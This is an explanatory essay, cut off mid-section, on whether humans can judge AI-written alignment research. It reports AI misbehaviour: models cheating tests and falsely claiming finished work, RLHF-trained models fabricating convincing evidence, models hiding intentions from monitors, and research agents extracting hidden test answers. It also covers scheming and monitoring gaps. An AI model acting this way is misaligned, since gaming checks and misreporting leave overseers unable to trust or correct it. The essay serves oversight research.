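# Approving AI-Generated Alignment Research That Reviewers Cannot Fully Judge

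## What automated alignment research is and who checks it

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of it is engineering, such as writing a test for dishonest answers and running it on a new model. Other questions are closer to philosophy, such as what a good score on that test implies about a much more capable model. In automated alignment research, AI systems called research agents do most of this work. They propose ideas, run experiments and write up results with little human help. People, called reviewers, still approve or reject research directions, results and judgements that a model is safe.

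### Why laboratories want AI to do the research

The main reason to automate alignment research is a shortage of people and time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems help build more capable ones faster. In the other, safe access to capable systems speeds up work on keeping their successors safe. If the first loop runs on fast and plentiful AI labour while the second depends on a few human experts, safety work falls behind unless developers slow down.

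Carlsmith takes his target from Jan Leike, who proposed a "minimum viable product" for alignment in 2022, while leading alignment research at OpenAI. Leike suggested building a system good enough to speed up alignment research, and leaving the problem of aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to people working with that system. In July 2023 OpenAI made this a company programme called superalignment, which aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The company disbanded the team in May 2024 but kept the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, gives March 2028 as the company's date for an automated AI researcher and adds that such a system could also do safety and alignment research.

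Carlsmith's version of the minimum product is demanding. It is AI labour that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues for aiming at it on the grounds that if people could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence without AI help, they could also build the minimum product, which is no harder, and use it to do the remaining work. This indirect route is therefore feasible whenever the direct one is, and may be feasible even when the direct one is not. Carlsmith concedes that one can dispute how much easier the minimum product is, and that both routes may fail. A laboratory could also have such a system without knowing it. If it cannot tell good alignment research from bad, it cannot confirm that its agents produce the good kind, and Carlsmith lists evaluation first among the things developers have to get right.

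Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, set out how the plan would run over several generations of models. Their group works at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Call the current model Agent N. Copies of Agent N, together with human researchers, study how to align the next model, Agent N+1. The end product is an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of

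P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate should be calibrated, so that about 95% of the models rated 95% likely to be safe are safe. If the estimate is high enough, the laboratory deploys Agent N+1, which then joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. People delegate more of the work at each step. This process depends on the first agent not scheming, and on each new model being only a little more capable than the last. Bowkis and colleagues add that if Agent N+1 will itself do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough.

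### One project in four stages

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its next model will stay honest when nothing in its surroundings suggests that anyone is watching.

The project begins when someone decides that the question deserves computing time and chooses an approach. The team could write test scenarios, look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity, or deliberately train a small model to be dishonest and see whether the test catches it. People approve these choices today. OpenAI states that its staff set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and its usage data show that very little of its agents' output goes to high-level planning. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic sees choosing which problems are worth solving as the main thing its model Claude still does much worse than people.

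Agents then carry out the experiment by building the scenarios, running the model through them and grading the transcripts. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this seemingly mechanical work involves many judgement calls, including which behaviours to look for, how to construct the environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript. A researcher approves the plan and perhaps samples the output. Machines already do much of the line-by-line checking. HotHardware reports that Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer over all proposed code changes, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new constraint on the company's output.

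An agent can draft the write-up, which states a claim based on the transcripts, for instance that the model answered honestly in nearly all of the hidden scenarios. A researcher on the team then decides whether the claim follows from the data, whether it would hold outside those scenarios, and whether colleagues should rely on it.

The last step is the safety judgement, in which the laboratory combines this result with everything else it knows about the model and decides whether to release it. Company staff make the decision, and Bowkis and colleagues note that the evidence behind it can be as informal as a survey of researchers. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed one such case, the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI doing AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Its objections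 to the staff survey included the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. An outside group can publish such a verdict but has no vote on release. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even the group's access is at the company's discretion. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access.

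Bowkis and colleagues expect these roles to shift. In the later period they sketch, agents invent the research paradigms and metrics, propose directions within them, and increasingly assemble the overall safety assessment. People still evaluate the output and allocate resources, much as a funding body judges the results of a grant. A person would still give all four approvals, but would know far less about how the work was done.

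### How much of the work AI does in late 2026

Most of the available numbers are self-reported. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

Anthropic published the most direct measure of AI's role in AI research and development on 17 September 2026. It reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which the research group Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. Anthropic places more than 90% of its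 work at AL3 or above and none at AL5. These ratings are Anthropic's own assessment, based on internal records such as Slack messages.

In its September post, OpenAI claims to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday; before June, total agent running time had been below total human labour. Agent-workdays measure running time, and OpenAI warns that such easily gathered figures are hard to interpret. A more informative figure is that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also states that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems.

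Newer evidence comes partly from outside Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. Their best guess, as summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attribute about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. Readers cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that drawback in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and argued that the details would have helped others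 go faster. He also said METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

These figures describe AI research in general, most of which aims at making models more capable, so the 26% should not be read as the share of alignment research that Claude leads. In one sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For the portion that AI itself drove, the share was about 12%, Mint reports. The figures are consistent with the four stages, in which agents do much of the experimental work and people keep control of direction and release. They include almost no information about how well people check the agents' work.

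### Work that people can check and work that they cannot

The worry is that reviewers will approve slop, meaning research that looks sound to them but is wrong or does not solve the problem. How easily slop passes review depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues, following later work by Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum.

Tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical theorem, have clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on them. Fuzzy tasks, such as saying what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Fuzziness alone need not be a problem. Hardly anyone can write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people are very good at judging whether an answer is right.

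A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically wrong, which is worse than being uncertain. Pooling the opinions of ten reviewers cancels some of the error if their mistakes are unrelated, but only makes them more confident if they all lean the same way. Bowkis and colleagues give the aether as a historical example. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travelled through this invisible medium, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give up the idea.

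Their main example in alignment is deciding what to infer about real safety from a test result. A laboratory cannot put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what happens. It has to study alignment proxies, which are measurable stand-ins such as an honesty test, and judge how closely they reflect the property it cares about. Capability researchers seldom face this problem, since they can train a model, score it on a benchmark and try again. Physicists could also be wrong about the aether for decades without causing serious harm, but an over-optimistic safety assessment may lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

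The claim that alignment judgements belong in this class relies on analogy with other sciences, because judgements about a highly capable model can't be scored against a known true answer. The argument that reviewers would approve flawed work even from an agent that doesn't intend to deceive them depends on this claim.

### Three kinds of enfeeblement

Writers on AI risk use "enfeeblement" to mean a society's loss of know-how as it hands more of its work to machines. Applied to research, it means that reviewers lose the ability to judge AI work, which can happen in three different ways.

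People can lose skills they don't use. A researcher who used to debug experiments by hand, but now only reads an agent's account of the debugging, may after some years no longer notice when the account is wrong. Experiments on skill loss could test whether this happens to reviewers and how quickly.

AI can also produce output faster than people can read it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an account of Anthropic's own study, reports that by August 2026 the agents that individual employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees. The same agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Work still stops until a person answers, which could be reassuring, but the waiting also gives the company a strong reason to have people answer faster or less often. An engineer quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic.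 Its Report Explains Why* described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

People already review only a small fraction of the transcripts flagged in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents for dangerous behaviour, which is separate from checking the quality of their research. Mint reports that the company's offline system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50, or one in 2,000, to people. Shorter development cycles also limit checking because, as 80,000 Hours points out, they leave less time to verify each model before it helps build the next.

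Finally, the work can become too hard for anyone to check unaided. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to design more elaborate experiments and to base safety assessments on concepts unfamiliar to people. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that average crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory even with AI assistance.

Only fading skill is a decline in the reviewer's own ability. An overloaded reviewer could still do the job with more time and a shorter queue, and a reviewer facing work that has become too difficult may be more skilled than ever. These problems therefore need different remedies. Practice might restore a faded skill, but it won't clear a backlog. More time helps with a backlog, but not with an argument that no human can follow. That last problem calls for either scalable oversight (methods that use AI help to let people judge work they could not judge alone) or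 a decision not to rely on the argument.

All three lead towards what Carlsmith calls hand-off, the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. He distinguishes this from automation, since agents could do all of the research while people evaluate it as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. But when reviewers find no problems, an outsider can't tell whether there are none or the reviewers can no longer see them, so a laboratory could reach hand-off without deciding to.

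## Why reviewers might approve flawed work from an AI that is not deceiving them

A laboratory could approve a false solution to the alignment problem even if its research agents have no hidden aims and its reviewers are careful. This could happen if the agents are better at producing research that looks right than at producing research that is right, on questions where the reviewers cannot tell the difference.

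### How slop could lead to disaster

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2025 that the most likely route to catastrophe from AI is people approving flawed work from an AI that isn't deceiving them. In his simplified model, an early system of roughly human ability speeds up research, and superintelligence comes later. He assumes that superintelligence will kill or permanently disempower people unless someone first solves technical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. He thinks most of the danger comes from the later system, and that the early one matters mainly because people hope to use it to solve those problems.

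In his story, the laboratory's alignment team asks the early system how to align a superintelligence, and the system produces slop. The team can't try the proposal on a real superintelligence without taking the risk it wants to avoid, and its experience comes from weaker models, so it can judge the proposal by little except whether the argument sounds right. An argument that sounds good to these researchers is easier to find than a correct one, so the system will tend to find it first. The team accepts the proposal, the laboratory uses its AI to build stronger AI, and people discover the mistake too late or never. Adding more generations of AI between the early system and the superintelligence doesn't remove the problem, since each generation has to solve the alignment problems of the next.

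Wentworth thinks 2% to 20% is a sensible range for the chance that an early system schemes successfully, but he thinks slop and similar honest failures account for more of the danger. He offers no calculation for this comparison, which depends heavily on how hard superintelligence is to align. Researchers disagree about how hard that is.

An AI that produces slop in alignment research could still advance capabilities, because engineers can test capability ideas quickly and discard the many that fail. They can't filter alignment proposals for a future system this way, so an agent that is mediocre at both kinds of research could advance only capabilities. This is a reply to the objection that an AI that produces slop is a weak AI, whose ideas for building stronger AI would also be slop, so the second stage would never arrive. The objection has more force for capability work whose results take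 a long time to appear. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that flatters its developers by endorsing a bad overall plan for building advanced AI, which would slow them down.

The danger from slop also depends on what the company would do without it. If an agent answered "I don't know", the company would know that it had no solution. A cautious company might then stop, but might go ahead if it mistook slop for a solution. A company determined to go ahead would do so in either case.

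Wentworth expects AI agents to produce real breakthroughs in fields like physics and biology while producing slop in alignment. Training rewards correct answers where people can check results, but where they can't, evaluators have predictable biases, and work that appeals to those biases can score higher than better work. This responds to another objection, that agents would clearly be capable of more than slop if they solved old problems in those fields and made surprising predictions that came true.

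An agent that has learned to find the truth and one that has learned to satisfy expert checkers will give different answers only where the checkers are wrong, so success on checkable problems can't show which of the two an agent has learned. Some people still expect training on checkable tasks to carry over to fuzzy ones, and models do already write well, which is a fuzzy skill. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing reliably, so training on human feedback explains that success without any transfer. A strong record elsewhere is therefore good evidence that an agent can write experimental code or prove a theorem for an alignment project, but much weaker evidence about its judgement of what an honesty test implies for a more capable model.

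### Why human review would miss some errors

Wentworth's story does not explain in much detail why competent reviewers would miss the flaw. Bowkis and colleagues give a fuller argument, setting aside deliberate sabotage by a scheming agent as a separate risk.

The argument starts from the overall safety assessment. The research programme succeeds only if this assessment is calibrated and shows low risk. If the researchers correctly conclude that they have found no solution, the programme has failed, but the laboratory knows it. The dangerous outcome is an assessment that wrongly shows low risk.

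The next premise is that producing the assessment requires tasks that are hard to supervise. Researchers must interpret alignment proxies, combine studies whose uncertainties are linked, and decide which lines of research should get resources. Reviewers will miss some errors on these tasks whoever does the work, because an agent that learns from people's judgments inherits their biases.

Current models already make serious errors on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs and reports that oversell incomplete work. They also cite two developer documents from April 2026, which report that on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misreport their work, but not that reviewers believe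 them. The developers knew the tasks were impossible, so the false claims were easy to spot. The argument also requires that errors be harder to catch on tasks where nobody knows the answer.

A natural reply is that checking is often easier than inventing. Someone who could never have found a proof may still be able to follow it. Carlsmith adds that anyone who thinks people could align a superintelligence without AI help must already believe people can recognise good alignment research, since those people would have to judge their own work.

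A reviewer can usually examine an alternative explanation that an agent says a paper overlooks, but has nothing specific to examine if the agent says the paper overlooks nothing. A critic of Carlsmith's essay gives the example of two measurements of how long the brain takes to reabsorb chemical messengers, one of about 1 millisecond and the other of about 10. Repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers. The likely explanation is that one experiment measured something else, such as how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between two cells. Carlsmith answers that researchers could test this explanation once an AI suggested it. That is true, but they would first need to know that an explanation was missing.

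Checking works well for proofs, code and claims with testable predictions, but it is much less reliable for fuzzy judgements. A safety assessment is harder to check because it is largely a claim that nothing important is missing. Experts still disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. Carlsmith also recognises that reviewers often have good reason to believe a human colleague is honestly trying to get the answer right, but may have less evidence of this about an AI.

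### What training for approval does to errors

The argument so far applies to human and AI research alike, but Bowkis and colleagues also claim that AI errors will be harder to spot than human ones, partly because of how developers train the agents. All researchers want their colleagues' approval, but training on human feedback optimises an agent for it much more directly. This training discourages errors that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss, which it may even reward.

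Suppose that an agent writes 100 flawed papers, half with obvious flaws and half with subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones, so they reject 50 papers and approve 50. Training on their verdicts then eliminates 40 of the papers with obvious flaws. Of the 60 flawed papers that remain, reviewers reject 14 and approve 46. The agent has improved a little, but the reviewers now find 14 flawed papers instead of 50 and could easily conclude that the problem has mostly gone away. A flawed paper's chance of approval has risen from 50% to about 77%.

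In this example training only removes errors. It could also teach an agent to make its remaining errors more persuasive, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to earn high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities:

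- R*, whether an output is actually correct
- R_human, whether a person with limited time judges it correct
- R_train, the automatic score that stands in for that person during training

Training increases the reward the model is trained on (R_train). Developers hope that the true quality of its work (R*) will rise too, but human evaluators' ratings (R_human) may rise while R* stays the same.

The experiment used two tasks for which the researchers knew the right answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one built from human judgements of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbot replies. In the second, a model wrote short programs. The researchers scored each program automatically, rewarding it for passing the two simplest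 tests available, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Each comparison used 250 questions.

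| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

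Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain those figures. The evaluators didn't become lazy either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task throughout, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

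The outputs suggest what training changed. The reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which many faulty programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from the model before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. Models trained instead to be correct misled evaluators far less often.

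Wen and colleagues also tested a deception detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at finding bad code from a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from ordinary approval training.

Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found what they consider major bugs. On the reading task, the code cut each passage to about 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the passages average around 5,000. Using GPT-4o as a judge, the researchers estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage at all, so it had no way to reward correct answers. When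 the researchers ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then corrected the setup for the reading task that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the training reward rose, so the other changes explain part of the difference.

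Chandna and colleagues reran only this setting and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming result is better supported than the reading results, though about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short. Wen's team said the restrictions were part of the design because real evaluators also lack time and information, but the paper did not mention the restrictions. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems that optimised for feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

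The published percentages are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does, even for the small models of that time. But the correction helps show when the danger arises. In the original reading task, the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the trained model usually could not find the right answer, so training could reward almost nothing but persuasion. When both had the full passage, training improved accuracy. On a crisp research task, reviewers can see enough for training to push agents towards correct work. On a hard-to-supervise task, they may be more like the reward model that never saw the passage. The comparison is imperfect because a capable research agent would normally have read the material it was writing about.

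### Unfamiliar errors, shared errors and too much to read

Agents may also make mistakes that people rarely make, and reviewers might not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", a file name that could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information could leak in ways that no reviewer would check.

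Once someone has noticed a bad file name, though, a simple program can search for others. Unfamiliar mistakes are most dangerous the first time they occur, and on crisp tasks a failed run will often expose them. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how common such mistakes are or how often reviewers miss them, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Errors are also more likely to repeat across studies when copies of the same model run them. Separate groups of scientists bring different habits and training to a question, so one group may notice what another missed. Copies of a model share their weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and their training data. If one copy misreads a result, a second copy that repeats the study may misread it in the same way, and a reviewer will see two studies that agree. Human fields have shared blind spots too, so the difference is one of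 degree. Reviewers who overlook such links between studies can be overconfident in a safety assessment even when every individual study is sound.

The amount of research makes these links harder to find. An assessment based on thousands of AI-written studies can contain many more hidden links than one based on a few dozen human-written papers. More studies also mean more total errors and more pressure on reviewers to read quickly.

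Reviewers who know about slop might trust AI research less, giving a million AI-written papers only as much weight as a few thousand human ones. The main harm would then be wasted effort, with little false confidence. This is a reasonable expectation where reviewers can estimate how often the work is wrong, for instance by rerunning a sample of experiments. On hard-to-supervise tasks, they would miss many of the errors in the sample too, so they couldn't tell how much to discount the rest. They might also discount selectively, accepting the findings that fit what they already believe.

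Once agents design their own measures of progress, a single hidden flaw in a metric would affect every study that optimises for it.

Finally, some correct solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot follow, such as rules of thumb that an AI has learned from vast amounts of data. Reviewers would at least know that they did not understand such an argument, and could refuse to rely on it. But they might still approve it because the AI has been right before or because a competitor is moving ahead. This concern applies mainly to later generations of AI. The system that Carlsmith wants to build first only has to match top human experts, so they should be able to follow much of its work.

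### Why trial and error may come too late

Science has progressed even though scientists have often judged badly, because later work exposes many of the mistakes that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but point out that this correction works better in some fields than in others. Errors last longer in psychology, where researchers often can't test a hypothesis with much confidence, than in physics, where they usually can. A field can also become less reliable without its members noticing.

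In alignment, a mistake may come to light only when it causes a disaster, and people may not get a second attempt. Developers can still use some trial and error by testing their methods on current models, which do limited damage when they misbehave and often reveal their intentions in their written reasoning. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, some mistakes should appear while they are still survivable. Bowkis and colleagues reply that methods that work on models weaker than people may fail on models that surpass them. Repeated testing can therefore correct many errors in today's methods, but it can't by itself show that the next generation will behave the same way.

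They conclude that agents need to perform well on hard-to-supervise tasks the first time, and that training on human approval won't achieve this. Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because companies that want AI to find cancer treatments, design products or plan business strategy also need to know whether its work is good. They have strong commercial reasons to pay for better ways to judge it, and alignment researchers could use the same methods.

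Carlsmith sees limits to this hope. Mistakes may matter less in other industries, so their methods may not be reliable enough. The methods could also arrive too late if companies automate AI research well before they automate the rest of science. And some alignment questions are more like philosophy than biology, in that neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle them.

Many businesses can also avoid the problem by waiting for results. A company that hires a bad head of marketing will eventually notice that it has no new customers. Similarly, an investor could give an AI $100,000, ask it to make $1 billion, and reward it only after the money had arrived and a year of checks had found nothing illegal. The investor would never need to understand the business plan. Much of the economy could automate its work this way without anyone learning to judge an AI's reasoning in advance. The research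 most likely to help with fuzzy alignment tasks would come from industries that can't safely wait for results, such as bridge building, where a bad design may fail catastrophically long after it is approved.

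## Sorting research tasks by how well they can be checked

A laboratory that accepts these arguments can still give agents a great deal of work. It first has to decide which tasks to delegate, and the safest are those where reviewers would notice if an agent did badly. "Alignment research" is too broad a category for this decision, because a single project can include both an easily tested script and a conclusion that nobody can test.

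### How people judge different kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge it. In what he calls "number go up" work, they mainly check whether an agreed measure has improved, such as how well a language model predicts internet text. Research on making models more capable has many such measures. Alignment research has some too, such as how often a model flatters users or cheats on tasks.

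In "normal science", which includes most of biology and physics, the questions are fuzzier. Reviewers ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the interpretation fits the other data, and what to try next. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record on these questions because experiments keep contradicting bad ideas and because people can check mathematics fairly reliably. The record is worse where these checks are missing. Physicists struggle to settle debates about theories that make no testable predictions, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

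People judging conceptual research can't check a claim mathematically or test it soon enough to correct their judgment. They can only think about it and argue over it. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, predictions about the far future and some political debates. Research is conceptual in this sense because of how people have to judge it, regardless of how much abstract thinking went into it. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside the category because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Questions can also move out of the category. For example, researchers could only theorise about AI systems that deceive their trainers until models became capable enough to experiment on.

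Much alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith points out that its experiments are unusually convenient because researchers can examine and alter the inside of a model and repeat experiments at computer speed. He would automate this empirical work first and use a great deal of it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build his minimum product without major untestable conceptual advances.

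This plan depends on how cleanly the empirical part can be separated from the rest. Bowkis and colleagues stress that an ordinary experiment can end in a judgement that is hard to supervise, and Carlsmith accepts that the safety case for even the minimum product is partly conceptual. They differ mostly over how much of this work there is and whether people could do it without much help from AI.

### Judging the work or judging its source

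Reviewers can examine a piece of research itself or the process that produced it. A physicist could judge a textbook on string theory by following its arguments, but most other people would have to rely on the authors' reputations and the peer review. Carlsmith notes that real judgements usually mix the two. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. The same story from a far cleverer suspect would be weaker evidence.

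A code review that catches an employee's honest mistakes may miss a bug the employee has hidden, so the manager also needs some reason to trust the employee. Reviewers can look for a reason to trust an agent by studying how its behaviour carries over from work they can judge to work they can't. For example, if they can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train the agent on level 1, test it on level 2, and treat success as evidence of how it will do on level 3.

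An agent that had only learned to satisfy its graders would pass this test too, so Carlsmith also wants tools that show what a model is trying to do. He warns that a scheming AI could distort the results of behavioural tests.

### Three tasks compared

These distinctions suggest questions to ask before delegating a task, and the table below applies them to three real examples. The first is a study Anthropic researchers published in August 2026, in which agents trained a small model to avoid sycophancy, the fault of agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. The second, from Carlsmith's list of empirical research, is a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues. They found that penalising a model for stating bad intentions in its written reasoning led it to hide them and keep cheating. The third is Google DeepMind's overall approach to the safety of human-level AI, also from 2025, which Carlsmith classes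 as conceptual.

| Question | Reduce a model's sycophancy | Find out whether penalising bad reasoning stops cheating | Write an overall safety plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people fix a measure of success in advance? | Yes, scores on several tests | Partly, since they can count cheating but must interpret the change | No |
| Could an experiment or proof expose a mistake before anyone relies on the result? | Yes, a test that the agent has never seen | Yes, a repeat with other models and tasks | Only for parts of the plan |
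| Can people try the agent on similar tasks with known answers? | Yes | Yes, with findings that were missing from its training data | Hardly, because experts disagree about the answers |
| Carlsmith's category | Number go up | Normal science | Conceptual |

An agent could do nearly all of the work on sycophancy if people oversee the tests. It could also run the cheating experiment, though a researcher should decide what the result means and which follow-up would challenge it. Agents can help with a safety plan by drafting sections or looking for flaws, but a laboratory that adopted an agent's plan because the reasoning sounded right would be making the mistake in Wentworth's story.

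### Training a strong model with a weak one's labels

Anthropic's researchers have tested delegation at the easily checked end twice. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving an open alignment problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. (Jiaxin Wen also led the 2024 experiment on training for approval.)

The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A weak model takes the place of the people. It labels examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from these labels. The goal is for the stronger model to learn the task without copying the mistakes. In this study, the weak model had about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the stronger one had four billion. The main task was to decide which of two chatbot replies was better.

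The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

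Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after what Anthropic describes as five further days. The agents' work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent ran its own experiments and shared its findings and code with the others.

The comparison favored the agents, since two people working ten hours a day for a week would put in only 140 hours, and the agents could build on the researchers' versions of the older methods. Still, it shows that a laboratory can buy a lot of progress on a problem like this for less than many companies pay a researcher in two months. Wen and colleagues also say that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than inventing those solutions would have.

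One of the agents' methods estimated how often the teacher was wrong on each kind of example. It combined the teacher's label with the strong model's own prediction, giving the label less weight where the teacher was unreliable. This method had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The researchers then tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system, and gained half a point on a test of helpfulness, which was too small to distinguish from noise.

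Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the larger model's opinions poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking. They may be right, but one failed attempt isn't enough to tell whether a better one would have worked. The researchers had more success moving two of the agents' methods from chat to mathematics and coding, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. That second method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse on code.

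The agents also took shortcuts. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, picked out lucky training runs, extracted hidden test answers from the scoring service and, on the coding task, ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found other shortcuts. Limiting how many times agents could submit answers helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

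Testing a method on data that differs from its training data is a common safeguard, but it didn't reliably work here. On mathematics and coding, some shortcuts also raised scores on the harder problems the researchers had set aside for this test, because both sets contained the same accidental patterns. The team had chosen the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to exploit, but even there the agents could submit as often as they liked and see each score, so the test questions in effect became practice questions. This makes the method that carried over to two new fields better evidence of a real discovery than the 0.97 score. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

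### Fixing ten known failures

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), kept the agents further from the answers. It covered ten faults that researchers already knew how to measure, including sycophancy, deception, invented facts, leaks of private information, and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into helping with something harmful. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model.

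An agent would read the literature and earlier results, write a short description of a method before seeing how it performed, and train the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy answers from a more capable model. An AI monitor read their code to enforce these rules.

Each fault had three to five tests. For each test, the program calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0. The agents therefore had to improve on every test. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general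 knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

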